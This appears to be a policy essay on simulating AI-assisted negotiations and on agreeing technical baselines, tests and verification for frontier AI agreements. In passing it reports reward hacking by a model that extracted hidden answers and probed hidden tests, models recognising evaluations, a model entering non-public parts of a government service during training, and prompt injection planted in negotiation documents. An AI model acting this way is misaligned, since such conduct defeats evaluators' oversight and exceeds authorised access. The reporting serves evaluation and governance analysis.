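García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the test with other models, playing ten games with each. GPT-4o Mini succeeded in eight games but never satisfied all six parties. García, Hájková and colleagues also had the proposer work without messages from the other parties, and in many scenarios it did about as well as six parties negotiating. The public description of the game names parties such as the "Environmental League", so the proposer can guess much of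 what they want. The other parties do not vote, because the program accepts for them whenever an offer meets their threshold. A high success rate may therefore reflect the proposer's ability to guess what the parties want more than its ability to negotiate.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found that models did not perform consistently from one game to the next, so the test cannot rank them reliably. They also found two faults in the original code that could inflate the success rate. It lowered the proposer's threshold by ten points, and if the proposer failed to make a valid final offer, it counted the last valid one instead. All five games were about construction projects, which makes them less varied than they seem.

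Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, used documents from a climate negotiation exercise to build games in which the parties make binding commitments one at a time instead of voting on a single final package. This is closer to talks in which delegations settle one clause before opening the next. No solving method they tried was best in every kind of game.

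### Solving a negotiation and imitating one

A delegation that wants a forecast needs models that behave as people plausibly would, which includes conceding late, misreading who has leverage and sometimes failing to agree. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, calls a model used this way a "sampler" and a model that looks for the best move a "solver".

In Andric's simulations, a public authority and four interested parties negotiate a regulation for up to fifteen turns. Two scenarios concern trading limits for banks, and one concerns emergency electricity cuts. The parties have ranked goals and red lines but no point scores. On each turn, one of them supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counter-offer or leaves, and gives a short reason. If issues remain open at the end, the authority decides them. A fixed rule, rather than a language model, classifies the outcome.

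| Players | Runs | Negotiated endings |
|---|---|---|
| Models without private notes | 180 | 1 |
| Models with the provider's reasoning mode switched on | 135 | 0 |
| Models that kept short notes on the negotiation | 180 | 141 |
| Hand-coded players that concede as time runs out | 15 | 14 |

The models had to write the notes themselves, under five headings: their own concessions, other parties' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents, and open issues. When Andric instead gave them a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained, or let them think privately without headings, every run again ended without agreement.

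A model's transcripts can look realistic even when every run ends the same way. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched on softened its positions in 93 per cent of runs, and no two runs followed the same path, yet all fifteen ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-offer on every turn of every run. An organiser who read a few transcripts would probably have approved DeepSeek for a simulation and rejected GPT-5.2, although the two models produced identical forecasts.

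Taking notes did not make the models realistic either. Gemini, for example, compromised in 42 of its 45 runs with notes, whereas real American negotiations of this type reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. Andric therefore proposes rejecting any set-up in which almost all runs end the same way, whether in agreement or in deadlock.

One objection is that refusing to concede may have been sensible, because the parties faced no penalty for leaving the decision to the authority. Andric replies that the hand-coded players usually reached agreement under the same rules. But those players were programmed to concede, so their results show that agreement was possible, not that people would have reached it. Testing groups of human players would settle the question, but Andric did not do this.

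### After the agreement

Even a realistic rate of agreement would not show whether the agreements were good. In Kong, Yang and Hou's *TradeWar* (2026), six invented countries negotiate over tariffs and market shares once a year for five years. A program checks whether each deal is feasible before carrying it out. A deal could fail this check if two countries agree on "market access" without naming a change the program can make, or if an exporter promises more than it can produce. At the end, each country gets a score for economic health that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and progress towards its import and export targets.

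| Player | Proposals accepted | Economic health |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also learns from the results of earlier deals | 85% | 68.8 |

The agreement rate ranks the five players in the same order as economic health, the measure of the deals' value, so Kong and colleagues go too far in calling the rate a poor proxy for that value. But the rate is a bad guide to the size of the differences between players. Moving from fixed rules to a language model added 40 points of agreement and about 10 of economic health, while moving from that model to TACTIC added 10 points of agreement and nearly 12 of economic health.

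The same researchers designed TACTIC and its test, which may have favoured TACTIC, and they say the simulation does not predict real policy. Organisers could still borrow the idea of carrying out each deal. After a simulated agreement on incident reports, for example, a referee could invent six incidents and check which ones the text would require a developer to report.

### Models playing real countries

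*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with graduate students in four crisis simulations. Three concerned the Middle East, tensions in the Arctic, and the dispute between the United States, China and Taiwan. The fourth, about an American wildfire, had only one round. Each group of students played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a list. The models received the same briefings and lists.

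| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude | 53.3% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Grok | 25.4% | 22.5% |

Each list had three to six actions, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. In the second round, every model scored within that range or just below it. The first-round scores were higher. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, so even a model that imitated a student perfectly might not score 100 per cent. A model that did match the students every time still might not match a government.

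The match was closest for the wildfire and weakest for the Arctic, where the United States and the European Union were in dispute over Greenland. The reasons in the models' output were mostly stability, coordination and lower risk, with little adversarial reasoning. This is worrying for a delegation that wants to predict a rival's behaviour, because the models seem least reliable where interests conflict most.

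A wargame run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025 led to a similar criticism. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The prompt weighted Russian institutions, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily, and penalised escalation. In each of the five turns, ChatGPT had to produce a single national decision.

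ChatGPT played a coherent and sometimes difficult opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT had Russia send armed coast guard ships to block the way, protest to the UN Security Council, ban exports of Arctic crude oil and stage footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some of the attachés then wanted to keep pressing, while others urged restraint. Exposing such a split among allies is useful even if the real Russia would have acted differently.

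The attachés and outside experts on Russia nevertheless found ChatGPT too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took the kind of disproportionate, personal risk that they associate with Putin. At one point it proposed a UN environmental conference that served no apparent Russian goal. Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's personality. She suggests adding a profile of the leader, and triggers such as a perceived humiliation that would make the simulated Russia much more willing to take risks. These changes could make it too impulsive instead of too bureaucratic. Nobody has yet tested them, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

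### Testing a simulation against the record

Researchers often wait about 25 years for the minutes of closed negotiations. In *Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems as a Tool to Simulate Political Negotiations*, Arnold, Cross and colleagues therefore propose starting with the committees of the European Parliament, which leave a detailed public record. Their agents would start with the initial version of a document, then bargain and vote over several rounds to reach a final version. The researchers could use live streams and position briefings to tune the agents and check the results. Their conference abstract gives no results. Even if the method worked for the Parliament, it might not work for diplomats who negotiate behind closed doors under a consensus rule.

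The Geneva talks of November 2026 would make a good test of simulating a consensus negotiation. The tester would need a model with no web access and training data that end before the talks, and briefs based only on earlier documents. Ideally, someone would have written the briefs before the talks, to rule out hindsight. The tester would list the possible outcomes, run the simulation perhaps fifty times and compare the results with a simple forecast that nothing will change. The percentages in this table are invented.

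| Outcome | Simulation | Status quo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding protocol | 20% | 5% |
| "Elaborate" an instrument, legal status open | 40% | 15% |
| Keep the old mandate to "consider and formulate" | 30% | 75% |
| No agreement | 10% | 5% |

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its actual value, 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The conference chose "elaborate", so the simulation scores 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.50, while the status quo forecast scores 1.29.

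The simulation wins, but one negotiation is not enough to show which method is better. If both methods gave the same percentages for three more conferences, and all three kept their old mandates, the simulation would score 0.70 each time and the status quo forecast 0.09. Over all four conferences, the simulation would average 0.65 and the status quo forecast 0.39, so the delegation would have done better to assume that nothing would change.

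With little extra effort, the tester could also give one copy of the model all the briefs and ask it directly for the probabilities, much as García and colleagues let the proposer work alone. If the direct answer is as accurate as the simulation, the negotiation between the copies adds nothing to the forecast. Repeated runs matter too, although they only show how the model behaves. Andric calculates that even fifteen runs with the same ending are compatible with an underlying rate of about 80 per cent for that ending.

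### Errors and attempted fixes

Small differences in a prompt's tone can change the result of a simulated negotiation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all based on GPT-4o mini. The agents held about 120,000 two-party negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less of the value in the deals they reached, while dominant agents claimed more. A country brief that calls a delegation "firm" instead of "constructive" could therefore change the forecast even if the country's preferences stay the same. It would be prudent to have several people write each brief separately and compare the results.

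Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a stricter format, in which a program checks every message against the rules before delivering it. With both models, structured bargaining always ended in agreement. But unstructured talks also succeeded about 97 per cent of the time with one model and 93 per cent with the other, once the researchers had corrected errors in how their software read the messages. The checks also made the outcomes less variable. When three parties had to divide goods, the success rate was only 4.2 per cent, so the results give little reason to expect the method to work in larger negotiations.

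Organisers can instruct a model to be tougher if it agrees too readily. When Abdelnabi and colleagues told the proposer to maximise its own score, the success rate fell from 81 to 27 per cent. But in a simulation of real countries, organisers who gave such an instruction would be deciding how stubborn China is, which is one of the things they wanted to find out.

National stereotypes are harder to detect because they can resemble knowledge. GPT-4 correctly guessed 61 per cent of the other parties' preferred options from the description of the game alone. A model associates far more with the name of a real country than with "Environmental League", and it may act on those associations instead of the brief. Organisers could test for this by running the same brief under a real and an invented country name. If the results differ, the name is affecting them, though the test cannot show whether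 the real name makes them more or less accurate.

A model's training data may also include the outcome of a past negotiation. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite their game with new names for the parties and issues, and the success rate was 86 per cent, close to the original 81. The model's success therefore probably did not depend on the published exercise being in its training data. Disguising a famous treaty conference would be much harder, and the only safe test is to use negotiations held after the training data end.

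Comparisons between two versions of a simulation are less vulnerable to these errors than forecasts, because many of the same faults affect both versions. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which models repeatedly chose whether to attack one another. With two players and no communication, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. When the players could exchange non-binding messages, the figure fell to 42.5 per cent. When they knew in advance which round would be the last, every game ended in an attack. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave this way. A delegation could test a single clause by running a simulation with and without it, and then try the more surprising results on people.

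### Tools for diplomats and secret mandates

Diplomats could also use AI for research and preparation, without asking it to play a role. Harvard's Belfer Center is developing such tools through its MOVE 37 project, which its researchers presented in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that the researchers plan to build research agents, checks on sources, live transcription and translation, records of each country's position, and software for testing strategies. Human negotiators would keep the authority to decide.

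Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, told the panel that she would have liked such software to map countries' positions on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments. A delegation can check this kind of text coding against a sample coded by people, so it is a much safer use than predicting what a government will accept.

Charlie Posniak, one of the Harvard researchers, warned against simply asking a language model for advice. A fluent answer may be impossible to verify, and negotiators deliberately misrepresent what they want. He would combine language models with older methods such as game theory and decision analysis. The project also plans to develop ways to evaluate its tools. That would fill a gap, because many government pilots with AI lack any systematic evaluation, according to Robyn Scott, who spoke on the same panel and whose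 company Apolitical trains public servants.

A delegation that enters its mandate in a commercial system sends it to servers outside its control. The provider may keep a copy, and an intruder or a foreign court might obtain it. García and colleagues point out that using an outside provider gives attackers more ways in. The ministry can instead download a model and run it on its own machines. In their test, the best such model, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded in seven games out of ten, compared with eight for the commercial GPT-4o Mini. That difference is far too small to justify the risk of exposing a reservation level.

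A model can leak secrets even when it runs on local hardware. In the original scoreable games, GPT-3.5 revealed secret scores in 25 per cent of its public answers, while GPT-4 revealed none. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues traced most of the leaks in their own runs to the software. If a model left out the marker that separated its public answer from its private notes, the program sent everything to the other parties. The same fault in a tool that drafts messages to real delegations could reveal a government's lowest acceptable terms.

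Documents from other delegations are also a risk. Vaccaro and colleagues report that some competitors used prompt injection, planting text that the opposing model treats as an instruction. A proposal could contain such text where no human reader would notice it. Ministries should therefore keep their reservation levels out of any tool that reads outside documents.

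## Agreeing on technical facts and measurements

Score sheets, forecasts and country briefs all describe what a delegation wants. But delegations can also disagree because they believe different things about the same AI model, and concessions are the wrong way to resolve those disagreements.

Suppose three delegations, G, H and J, are discussing whether a new model needs an outside review before release. All three count the delay from a review as a loss of 10 points and think the review would halve the chance of a serious accident. They agree that without a review this chance is 4 per cent if the model can break into computer networks unaided, and 0.5 per cent if it cannot. Each delegation values the review's safety benefit at half that chance multiplied by the harm an accident would do.

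| | Can the model break into networks? | Chance of an accident | Harm, in points | Value of the review | Cost of the review | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Yes | 4% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | For |
| H | No | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 10 | Against |
| J | Yes | 4% | 200 | 4 | 10 | Against |

G and H have the same values but opposite positions. H would support the review if it learned that the model could break into networks. J already believes it can, but opposes the review because most of the harm would fall on other countries. J would change its mind only if the chance of an accident were above 10 per cent.

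An analyst who recorded only the delegations' positions would treat H and J alike. G might then offer H a testing fund in return for supporting the review, even though a convincing test alone would have persuaded H. J would support the review only if offered the fund or something else it wants.

G can tell H and J apart by asking each what it would do if an agreed test showed that the model could break into networks. If H says it would accept the review, G and H can sign a clause before anyone runs the test, making the review mandatory only if the model turns out to have the ability. Both can agree to this because each expects the test to prove it right, whereas J would refuse to sign.

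H may not be sincere. A country with large developers has a motive to doubt that their models are dangerous, and its officials may honestly believe what suits them. If H rejects every test G proposes and suggests none of its own, G should start treating it like J.

A conditional clause needs a technical baseline of definitions, measurements and facts that all delegations accept. Players in World Climate got much of this baseline from the C-ROADS simulator. Delegations discussing frontier AI have to agree on which systems the standard covers, where the threshold lies, which test to use, under what conditions to run it and how to interpret the result.

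### Whose companies a threshold covers

A standard can cover a model alone or a whole system, meaning the model plus its search tools, memory and filters. The choice affects who has to comply. A country with no frontier developers may have hundreds of companies that build products on foreign models, and a standard for systems would apply partly to them. A general standard also cannot set one acceptable error rate for every system because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They would leave acceptable error rates to separate standards for each sector.

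Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while a 2025 California law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and using it as a threshold doesn't require anyone to agree on a test.

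Suppose that the leading developers in three countries train their models with 3 × 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The European threshold covers the first two models, and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ covers only the first. The second country's delegation therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the Californian threshold, whatever technical arguments it gives. The third country's model falls below both thresholds, but it may be nearly as capable as the first if its developer trained it on a larger model's answers. The first country would then want a threshold based on measured capability, and the third would defend one based on compute.

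Capability is closer to what worries governments, but it is harder to quantify. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The companies' frameworks set capability thresholds, but often did not explain why the company chose them or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards call for that reasoning, but their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind, and committees update them slowly.

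Delegations could use the standards' approach by asking anyone who proposes a threshold how much harm they expect above it and how likely they think that harm is. From the answers, G and H would soon discover that they disagree about a fact.

### One model with two scores

Delegations that agree on a test can still get very different results if they use different set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

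Most of the difference came from the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and stores its notes. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testers can separately set how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
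|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a safety standard applied to every model that scored above 80 per cent, it would not cover Astra at any setting under the Standard harness. Under the Provider Adapter, it would cover Astra even with reasoning turned off. A compute threshold would treat Astra the same way in every case, because the same trained model produced all these scores.

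ARC Prize regards both harnesses as legitimate because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A delegation worried about misuse might want to know what a skilled attacker could get the model to do with any software. In a third harness, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote maze solvers and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize counts those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

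Developers have their own views on which test conditions are fair. In July, OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it had been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores rose with a harness that retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. A company wants the higher score when it is advertising a model, but it would have strong reason to defend a harness without these settings if a high score triggered legal duties. Delegations would therefore benefit from agreeing on test conditions before they know which companies a given score would affect.

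They should also check the conditions behind any figure they quote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's score of 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both used the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, rather than the nearly thirteen times suggested by the mixed comparison.

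Under the Provider Adapter, Astra scored above 96 per cent at every setting, so the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish Astra from anything better. If delegations tied a threshold to this test, they would soon need a new test and have to negotiate again.

### Counting a model's cheating

How to interpret a test result can be as contentious as the test conditions. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it put code in its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

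| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

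If a standard applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would fall below the threshold under the first method and above it under the other two. Delegations could defend different methods in good faith. An employer who wants to know how much ordinary work a model can do should count cheating as failure, but a government worried about cyberattacks might reasonably count a successful exploit as evidence of the ability it fears.

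METR still judged, from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. A delegation that already distrusted American companies would probably want another source.

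### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the safety institutes noticed something similar when they asked AI agents to carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools. One agent filled in a social security application with a fake identity it had created, then stressed the importance of using "such simulations" responsibly. The institutes found at least two such cases with one model and five with the other in the English runs.

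These counts include only models that mentioned the simulation. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that. More realistic tasks reduce the problem, but nobody can show that they remove it.

One delegation could read a clean test result as proof that a model is safe, while another could read it as a warning. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, but says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Delegations should agree beforehand on what further evidence, such as access to the developer's internal monitoring, would settle the matter.

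### The institutes' joint tests

The national AI safety institutes have run joint tests to find out why their results differ. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

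In a pilot reported by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the United Kingdom's and 96.4 in the United States'. The teams exchanged code and output logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

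On a reading-comprehension test, the British team scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the Americans at 82.7. Debugging could not remove the differences. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions. None of the three scores was wrong, so the teams found it more informative to report the range across methods. This matters for negotiations because a country with experienced testers will tend to find more capability in a model, and so more danger, than a country with a small laboratory.

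Later exercises added languages and human judges.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Llama-3.1 405B | English, with 14 languages in one test | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge |
| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Whether models refuse harmful requests |
| Third, led by Singapore | Two unnamed models | 9 | Fraud and leaks of personal data by agents |
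| Third, led by the UK | Two unnamed open models | Not a variable | Cybersecurity tasks |

In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent. In several languages, including Malay and Mandarin, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tended to be indirect because a flat refusal would seem impolite, so a grader looking for an explicit "no" could miss them.

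In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues had two language models judge whether an agent had behaved safely, and compared their verdicts with those of people. One judge disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the people. In one case, they classified a task as harmless although it required the agent to move money out of stolen accounts.

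People also sometimes disagreed with one another about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether unblocking a website was unsafe. Better software will not settle these questions, because they are about values. They affect what looks like a technical measurement, so two delegations could accept the same test but want different answers marked as correct.

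Human evaluators judged that one model behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in 23 per cent. Each model had only 156 tasks per language, so a score of 46 per cent in a single language has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A difference between, say, 46 and 41 per cent is too small to justify a clause in an agreement.

Results on the cybersecurity tests were more stable than the pilot would suggest. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped. The choice of test mattered most, because both models did far worse on one set of tasks than on the other. But on the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some but not all of its ten attempts. Those tasks count as solved if the standard measures what a patient attacker could achieve, but only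 in part if it measures what a model usually does.

The network drew on this experience in its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that testers always grade answers the same way, but allows them to adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most that model can do. They should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, typically the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. Otherwise they may measure how well they fitted the prompts to the questions.

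The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, or the interpretation of results. Negotiators on frontier safety will need guidance on most of these. The network plans to cover agents next. The United States, which helped lead the pilot, does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises, although the cybersecurity tests used software from its national centre.

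### ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore's proposed standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would take this work to SC 42, where China and the United States both have a vote. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore describe it as the first international standard of its kind. It covers benchmarking (scoring systems on fixed sets of tasks) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and is meant to let different laboratories reproduce and compare results. The draft builds on test tools that Singapore developed.

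A language model may not give the same answer twice, so delegations will have to decide what it means to "reproduce" a result. Bisconti and Galisai propose that the measured property should stay stable when conditions change within set limits. A standard might require each laboratory to repeat a test ten times on two kinds of hardware and publish the spread. If the agreed tolerance were 3 points, scores of 62 and 64 would count as the same result, but if the scores were 62 and 70, both laboratories would have to check their logs.

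A common method would have prevented Singapore's mistake in the pilot, and it could require everyone to name the harness used to produce a score. It would not set the score that counts as too high, which makes it easier to negotiate because the United States and China could accept the same method and attach different legal consequences to the result. Because SC 42 is slow, its drafters will have to describe methods general enough to still apply when any particular test is replaced.

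### Scientific reports as a source of facts

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the risks and capabilities of general-purpose AI. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. The report describes where experts disagree and does not recommend policies.

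This makes the report useful for narrowing a dispute. G and H could accept its account of how quickly models have improved at cyberattacks and stop arguing about the general trend. They could not use it to determine whether the specific model they are discussing can break into networks, because it is a summary of other people's evidence and its writers do not test models for governments. A yearly review also goes out of date quickly. Under the Standard harness, the best OpenAI score cited here rose from 7.8 per cent (Sol) to 62.7 per cent (Astra) within a few months.

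The UN's scientific panel has wider political backing than the report that began at a British summit, and many developing countries might trust it more. Like the report, the panel is meant to assess existing research without prescribing policy. But the United States opposed the panel and could dismiss an inconvenient finding as the work of a body it never accepted. American companies also hold much of the unpublished evidence about frontier models.

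Governments approve the summary for policymakers of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown. This process is slow and sometimes dilutes the wording, but delegations that want a binding baseline for AI may have to accept something similar for a short list of facts. For a specific model, a joint test would still be more useful than a report.

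### When to send an alert

The incident channel between the United States and China has no published threshold for sending an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not define a reportable incident, name the people who would staff the channel, or explain what should happen after an alert. The Shenzhen summit two days later did not publicly resolve these points.

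A real incident shows how much the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, a rule covering any unauthorised entry into a government system would have required an alert, but a rule covering only harm to people or the loss of personal data would not have.

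The narrower rule suits a country whose developers run many experiments and would rather not announce each mishap to a rival, but it leaves more room for misunderstanding. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Under the broader rule, officials who receive alerts every week may stop reading them carefully. The two governments could each apply both rules to a list of past incidents and compare which ones they would have reported. They would learn whether they disagree about the facts or about how much they are willing to reveal.

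### Tests too dangerous to publish

Delegations would trust a test more easily if they could read it, but some tests are dangerous to publish. A detailed set of tasks on biological weapons or cyberattacks can guide an attacker. Developers could also train their models on the published questions, which would raise the scores without making the models more capable. If a high score triggered legal duties, developers might instead train a model to fail those questions.

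UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal by its Canadian counterpart that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as chemical, biological and cyber datasets and successful ways of bypassing safeguards. This works well among institutes that already trust one another. A Chinese delegation, however, would have to trust a network that China does not belong to about the withheld material, and an American delegation would have the same problem with a secret Chinese test.

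Each government could instead write a hundred secret tasks of similar difficulty and give them to a laboratory that both accept. If a model solved 60 tasks from one set and 58 from the other, each government would have some reason to believe the other's figures. If it solved 60 and 20, one set might be much harder, or the developer might have seen the other set in advance. To find out which, at least one government would have to show its tasks to the other.

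## Verification and what delegations will accept

Even a laboratory that both governments trust can test only the models it receives. A delegation will also value an agreement less if it doubts that the other signatories will submit every covered model, report their accidents and keep their other promises.

In the invented negotiation, C gives 50 points to the package that all four delegations can accept, and all 50 come from mandatory incident reports. C benefits only if the others report. If C thinks they will with probability q, the package is worth 50q to it. C's reservation level is 45, so q has to be at least 0.9. If q is 0.8, the package is worth only 40 points, and C should refuse it. A and D need less assurance that others will report, because each would still get 60 points from the package if nobody reported anything.

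### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose that a party gains G points from a breach that nobody detects and loses L points if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, the breach is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The party has no reason to cheat when this is zero or less, which requires

p ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the chance of detection must be at least 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

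C should worry most about B, which values voluntary reports at 30 points. B gets 70 points from the package if it reports honestly and 100 if it secretly lets its developers stay silent. If the others find out and the agreement collapses, B falls back to its reservation level of 60. B therefore gains 30 points if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught, so the chance of detection has to be at least 75 per cent to deter it. A penalty that took another 20 points from B, such as losing access to a market, would lower the required chance to 50 per cent.

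The compromise in which a national institute runs the tests without foreign observers looks safer for C. On A's first estimate, C gets 30 points from the institute whatever happens to the reports, so it needs a q of only 0.3. But B scores exactly its reservation level on that package, so it loses nothing if the agreement collapses. Without a separate penalty, B would cheat unless detection were certain.

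False alarms make cheating harder to deter because they reduce the benefit of being honest. If an honest party also has a 10 per cent chance of losing those 30 points to a mistaken accusation, the required chance of detection rises from 25 to 32.5 per cent.

### What each method can show

Three reviews cover most of the proposed methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper for RAND. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI.

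| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state claims, which gives inspectors something to check | Whatever the state leaves out | Available now |
| Records of computing use | Whether enough computing is unaccounted for to train a forbidden model | Undeclared computers, and whether a model is dangerous | Needs research and a data centre that both sides trust |
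| Inspection of data centres | How many chips there are and where | What the chips are calculating | Available now, if governments let inspectors in |
| Chip-based reporting | Where a chip is and possibly what it ran | Chips that lack the feature or that someone has tampered with | Basic features exist, but a determined state could probably get around them |
| Outside evaluators in laboratories | How a developer trains, tests and monitors its models | Laboratories that do not admit them | In use at Anthropic since October 2026 |
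| Protection for whistleblowers | Any violation that an insider knows about | Violations known only to a few loyal people | Simple to set up, with uncertain results |

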